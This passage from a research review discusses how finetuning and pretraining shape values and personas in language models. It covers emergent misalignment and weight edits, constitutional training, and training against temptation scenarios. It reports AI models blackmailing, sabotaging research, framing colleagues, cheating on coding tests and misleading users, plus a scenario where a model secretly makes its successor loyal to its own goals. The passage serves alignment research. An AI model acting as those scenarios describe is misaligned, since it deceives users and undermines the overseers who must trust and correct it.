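so that the gradient no longer pushed these matrices to write along the persona directions. The model became just as misaligned, with 26.6% misaligned answers compared with 26.7% when he blocked nothing. It also learned the harmful training task equally well.

In the opposite experiment, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions. Misalignment still reached 11.5%, so weight changes along these directions can have an effect. But these changes weren't necessary, and the model learned the harmful task much less well with them alone.

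He next tried three edits to finished weights.

- The first tested whether the disposition could be separated from the ability to write bad characters on request. Nadaf took directions for a misaligned assistant, removed the part they shared with directions for fictional villains, and deleted the rest from six matrices of the original model. The ability to portray bad characters fell by more than the preference for misaligned answers did, although the difference could be noise.
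- The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. Misalignment did not fall selectively in any of them. The component made up only 0.3% of the total change.
- The third deleted the persona directions from what six matrices of the original model could write. Nadaf then added a persona vector to the activations, to see whether the edited model needed a larger dose than the original before the relative probability of misaligned answers rose by a set amount from its own starting level. It needed the same dose, and its response to increases in the dose was 21% steeper.

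If the 0.3% share refers to squared size, it is only slightly more than the roughly 0.23% of a weight change that twelve random directions out of 5,120 would contain on average. The weight changes therefore had hardly any special tendency to write along the persona directions.

The third edit's result is not very surprising either. The edit changed what six matrices write, but the added vector went straight into the residual stream, where later layers could respond to it as before. Nadaf got a more informative result when he searched the edited model for persona directions again. About 97% of what he found lay within the directions the edit was supposed to have cleared, because the other layers were still writing there.

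### Why activations are easier to change than weights

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so one direction in it can collect contributions from many places. A small calculation shows how finetuning can strengthen a persona without changing any weight along its direction. Suppose the original model has a late layer that turns a signal r into the persona direction q. Finetuning changes an early matrix so that, for an input x of length 1, it writes an extra amount ε of r. The weight change is

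ΔW = ε·r·xᵀ

If q and r are at right angles, then

qᵀΔW = ε(q·r)xᵀ = 0

and the change has no component along q. Yet the late layer, with its weights unchanged, now adds ε more of q.

In this example, stopping the early matrix from writing along q does nothing, because training doesn't require it to. Subtracting the q component from the weight change also does nothing, because the change has no q component. Deleting q from the activations after the late layer removes the whole effect. Nadaf found this pattern, though he hasn't traced the actual route in Qwen.

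The calculation also suggests a better way to choose what to edit. Let A = q·h be the activity of the persona direction. The slope of A with respect to all the weights, ∇A, includes indirect routes like the one through r. Calculating it takes one backward pass per prompt. Nadaf proposes choosing edits by this slope but has not tried it. The slope may differ from prompt to prompt, in which case no single edit would cover them all.

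Nadaf's three failed edits don't show that a disposition can't be removed from the weights, because he took directions from the activations and treated them as the right directions in the weights too. He also measured the effects of the edits only through the probabilities of fixed answers, without having the model write new ones. He had a more promising target in the eight directions shared by the weight changes of three misaligned models. An ordinary harmful finetuning run put 17.1% of its update along them, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. But blocking them during training reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and it badly damaged the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. Nobody has tried deleting them from a finished model.

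Interventions on activations can also fail if they cover too little. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized a chosen set of misalignment features in layer 20 during finetuning. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with longer training. They copied the original model's activations into the misaligned model at different points and concluded that the harmful signal was already present by layer 20, probably in directions that their features didn't include. Nadaf's deletion of whole directions still worked after a second pass, with 0.02% of answers misaligned.

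## When finetuning installs a value

Deleting a persona direction can stop a model from giving reckless advice, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a goal or only playing a reckless character. If finetuning has installed a value, the model should apply it to choices unlike the ones in training. For example, if de la Fuente and Conmy's model learned to value animal welfare from everyday advice, it should also mention bird collisions to someone planning a glass office tower. The value should also guide the model's actions, so a model that recommends cage-free eggs should buy them when it has a shopping tool.

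Trade-offs are a more demanding test. Suppose option A spares animals an amount of suffering s and costs c more than option B, and the model's choices follow

log[P(A)/P(B)] = w·s − v·c

where w and v are the weights it gives to suffering and money. It is indifferent when c = (w/v)·s, so w/v is the price it puts on a unit of suffering. With a value, that price should be roughly the same everywhere. A model that pays five dollars to spare a hen when planning a family's meals, but refuses to pay fifty cents when stocking a canteen, has probably learned a habit about family meals. People are inconsistent about such prices too, so this test gives a matter of degree.

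### Four moral outlooks taught through refusals

Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether a moral outlook carries over to new subjects. They began with a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests they took from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each:

- The consequentialist constitution judges acts only by their results.
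- The deontological one forbids acts such as torture and coercion whatever the benefits.
- The virtue constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics and makes the assistant's own rational flourishing its ultimate good.
- The subordinate constitution adapts Aristotle's account of the natural slave and leaves all ultimate ends to humans.

A larger model, Hermes 3, wrote the training answers. Over three rounds, it criticized the original model's answer to a harmful request by the standards of one constitution and rewrote it. All four final answers to a request for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation were refusals, but they gave different reasons. The consequentialist answer described the damage to the coworker and the team, while the deontological one cited the coworker's inviolable dignity.

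Each training set had 1,000 examples, half of them about ordinary helpfulness. The other half covered many kinds of harm in the broad sets, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow sets. Two other models screened out harassment requests that involved chemical or biological harm, and requests about illegal acts that involved misinformation, so that those subjects could serve as tests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

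| Constitution | All harms, broad training | All harms, harassment only | All harms, illegal acts only | Chemical and biological harm, after harassment only | Misinformation, after illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
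| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Del Pinal and colleagues call this emergent alignment. Which constitution ranked safest depended on the training data. The virtue model was safest after broad training, and the consequentialist model was safest after harassment training. They conclude that developers should judge an ethical outlook partly by how well it carries over to new cases.

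The gains are large, but the training taught refusal directly. A model with no moral outlook would make the same gains if it learned a rule to refuse anything hurtful and explain why. Del Pinal and colleagues did not train a comparison model on refusals written without a constitution, so we can't tell how much the constitutions contributed. HarmBench also doesn't test what the virtue model would do if its own flourishing conflicted with a user's interests, which is where its distinctive value would matter.

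### How far each outlook carried over

A second test separates the outlooks from general good behavior. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics. About half were worded so that someone with the outlook being tested should disagree. The table gives the percentage of answers that supported each outlook, for the original model and the narrowly trained ones.

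| Training | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 |
| Deontological, harassment | 96 | 35 | 89 | 53 |
| Deontological, illegal acts | 94 | 60 | 96 | 55 |
| Consequentialist, harassment | 32 | 84 | 76 | 38 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts | 56 | 75 | 86 | 45 |
| Virtue, harassment | 65 | 47 | 95 | 47 |
| Virtue, illegal acts | 60 | 69 | 91 | 53 |
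| Subordinate, harassment | 79 | 60 | 89 | 68 |
| Subordinate, illegal acts | 73 | 72 | 94 | 63 |

Each model's score was its movement toward its own outlook minus its average movement toward the other three. Over the two narrow datasets, the score averaged 37.5 percentage points for the deontological models, 33.9 for the consequentialist ones, 3.7 for the subordinate ones and 3.4 for the virtue ones. The virtue models had little room to move because the original model already supported virtue ethics in 93% of its answers.

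A generic good character can't explain why the deontological and consequentialist models moved in opposite directions. But the training answers contained moral doctrine as well as refusals. The deontological answer about the coworker, for example, includes the claim that the rightness of an act doesn't depend on its results, which is very close to some of the test statements. Some of the transfer may therefore be the model repeating doctrine from its training answers.

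The answers about obedience are better evidence. When asked whether it should listen to its superiors, the deontological model trained on harassment answered that duties hold even when people in power order wrongdoing. The consequentialist model answered that it should, because following direction makes work more efficient. Each answer applied the model's outlook to a question that would rarely come up in refusals about harassment.

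Consistency is more doubtful. After training on illegal acts, the deontological model supported deontology in 94% of its answers and still supported utilitarianism in 60%, about the same as the original model. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because many utilitarian statements are compatible with having duties. But judging statements one at a time can't show which principle the model would follow when the two conflict.

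Broad training did not always strengthen the outlook either. The broadly trained deontological model supported deontology in 63% of its answers, no more than before, though its support for utilitarianism fell to 16%. The broadly trained subordinate model mostly hedged. It supported deference less often than the original model, but rejected it in only 5% of its answers, compared with 40% for the original.

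Del Pinal and colleagues warn that choosing the best constitution separately for each kind of harm could leave a model with several half-formed outlooks. A model trained on the judgments of many different people may already have this problem.

### From chat to action

Refusing a request and agreeing with a statement both happen in conversation. A LessWrong post from May 2026, *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, tested whether a trained character also shows when the model has to act. It used three small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, that Maiya and colleagues had trained to voice characters such as a sarcastic, poetic or loving one. A classifier trained on the models' chat answers predicted the character from the text. Its F1 score is 1 when it finds every example of each character without false alarms.

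In ordinary chat, the classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94, close to the original results. Each model then worked through a task with simulated tools until it sent an email. On the text of those emails, the classifier scored 0.29 to 0.55, still well above chance (about 0.09). The drop was roughly 40 to 60 points according to the post's summary, but its discussion claims only a drop of at least 30 points in every case. The published ranges allow a drop as small as 31 points.

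A reader asked whether the email or the tools caused the drop. The author then removed the tool instructions and asked the models just to draft the email. Most of the drop came from the tool setting, and some came from writing an email.

The post is good evidence that a trained manner of speaking weakens when the model takes actions, but it isn't strong evidence about values. The classifier had learned to recognize the characters in chat and may miss them elsewhere. Most of the characters are also defined by tone, and a sarcastic person may still write a plain business email.

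In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that conduct can carry over much better. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with health conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. They trained a comparison model on standard data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

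The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. In one evaluation, which used programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A value should discourage cheating even in an unfamiliar setting like this one, whereas a rule about medical advice wouldn't.

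The effect depended on which behavior was rewarded. In a related experiment with conversations from many fields, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven of ten evaluations. When they rewarded ordinary helpfulness on the same conversations, none improved significantly.

The improved conduct was also somewhat harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the average score on health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336 for a model rewarded for beneficial traits in many fields, and from 0.395 to 0.144 for the comparison model. The rewarded model also resisted later finetuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had not been through reinforcement learning, so any long reinforcement learning run might have the same effect.

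Many of these results could be explained by a habit of honesty rather than a general concern for people. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is above chance but far lower than one would expect if a single value determined how well a model behaved everywhere.

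The two studies differ too much to say why conduct carried over but character did not. Maiya and colleagues trained small models on written answers and comparisons between answers, while Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a much more capable model for its own answers.

### Demonstrations and reasons

A dataset can show good actions with or without the reasons for them. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on Claude Sonnet 4, using scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. They first generated many similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation.

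They then added an instruction that encouraged the model to think openly about ethics, collected new transcripts and removed the instruction before training. The model resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but it explained its values more fully. The third dataset was their small set of advice conversations about users' ethical dilemmas.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misaligned choices in the test scenarios |
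|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | About 3 million tokens | 19% |

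The advice data is the most interesting case for identifying a value, because the model learned from other people's dilemmas and then acted better in its own. That model also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

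Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their result has another possible explanation. The plain demonstrations were answers the model had written without special instructions, filtered for good behavior. The model would already have given many of these answers, so it had little to learn from them. Adding an instruction, or having the model rewrite its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, made the training text better reasoned but also less like what the model would otherwise have written.

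In support of this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues report that misalignment fell further when the training prompt told the model to be ruthless but the answer was still highly aligned. This is inoculation in reverse, since the prompt makes the good answer less likely and leaves the model more to learn. A cleaner test would compare good answers with and without reasons that the model was equally likely to produce.

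The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement remained after further reinforcement learning. Stories can describe a character's thoughts as it decides, so they supply reasons as well as examples.

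The models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers, though the difference was smaller for open-ended questions about values. They also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. They had evidently learned facts about Claude's values without fully adopting those values as their own.

Resolution's *Thousand dimensional structure* (2026) reports that Li, Wichers and colleagues taught models the content of written behavioral specifications before chat training, and that this training generalized well to unfamiliar cases. It also describes an experiment on models with 1 billion weights, in which Minder and colleagues found that writing the assistant character into 10% of the pretraining documents worked better than adding it later.

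### Dispositions that begin in pretraining

If documents can teach values, the ordinary text in pretraining may already have taught some. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different collections of text. One collection was unfiltered, and another left out most discussion of AI. Two more added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one of these collections and badly in the other.

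The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents described situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they are a better test of generalization.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
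|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would be misaligned half the time, so the first and third rows show only weak preferences. The good examples had a much clearer effect. They also worked better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because the documents explained why the AI rejected the tempting option.

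Tice and colleagues then gave the models identical chat training on over two million conversations, followed by training on preferred answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model, so the disposition had persisted through a lot of later training. Adding those documents only in the last 1% of base-model training produced most of the benefit.

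But after chat training, the model that had read bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the unfiltered one, so the examples did not leave a lasting bad disposition. Good pretraining also did not protect models from emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later finetuned them on harmful data. Each model came from a single run, and the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting.

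OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers added 340 million tokens of good or bad examples after pretraining, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason on subjects such as math and coding. They gave it no safety training, so the documents' effect would be easier to see.

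On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the results were in the expected order, with smaller differences. On most chat evaluations, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tasks with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misconduct may make it more noticeable to the model during later training.

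These results limit what we can conclude from the two-option questions. Documents can change which option a model predicts an AI will choose in a written scenario, and that change can last through chat training, but it didn't extend to the actions of OpenAI's model. Kutasov and colleagues got better transfer from documents, but they used different texts and combined them with other training.

### Whether the ends belong to the character or the network

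If a model pursues a goal, that goal might belong to the character it voices or to the network behind the character. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe several possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the network only simulates characters, and all goals belong to them. On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster, the network has its own goals and uses the assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses among characters in a way that serves some goal.

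The best argument for the operating system view is that adapting a character from pretraining is simpler than building a separate agent. Behavior outside chat also gives this view some support. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a programming file. If the network had strong goals of its own, we might expect them to appear there too.

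The best argument against this view is that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any characters. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without studying human games. More reinforcement learning on language models gives them more opportunity to develop aims that no character from pretraining had. Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they did not find that their account predicted behavior any worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

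Their experiment with imaginary coin flips gives a more direct, though ambiguous, result. In one prompt, a user is about to flip a coin. Heads means Claude gets a probability problem, a task it likes, and tails means it must write a program for poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it favored the outcome with the better task on average, while the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

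Claude's preferences had therefore affected the user's words. The network might have acquired those preferences itself, or the assistant's traits might have carried over into other text. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is correct.

A router could also produce behavior that no character intends. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would answer honestly, but the system as a whole would mislead the user.

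Marks and colleagues do not say exactly where a value would be stored in each case, but their views suggest different places to look.

| View | Where a value would be stored | What should happen when the model voices another character |
|---|---|---|
| All ends belong to characters | Mostly in features for character traits formed during pretraining | The value changes with the character |
| A router has an aim | In the mechanism that chooses a character | Characters keep their own values, but the choice among them serves the aim |
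| The network has its own ends | At least partly outside the features for characters, perhaps in new ones | The value persists whichever character is speaking |

Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence for the first row. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more misaligned when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so at least some of its good conduct was tied to the Claude character. The coin flips suggest the opposite, because a preference appeared in text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

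The network's features don't settle the question either. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the chat-trained model. These features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, and they could be additions to the assistant's character or signs of something separate. Features reused from pretraining may also be easier to interpret than new ones, which would skew the evidence researchers find toward characters.

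Resolution points out that if all ends belong to characters, changing a model's character should be enough to change what it pursues. But if the network has ends of its own, the model could still behave badly despite the change. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the persona account is already incomplete and will remain so for future systems.

To test this, researchers could finetune a model on one value and then have it voice many characters who reject that value, both in conversation and while using tools. If the model's choices always matched the character's values, that would be good evidence that the finetuned value belonged to the assistant persona. If the model kept making the same trade-offs whichever character it voiced, and even in text not written as any character, the value would more likely come from the network itself.
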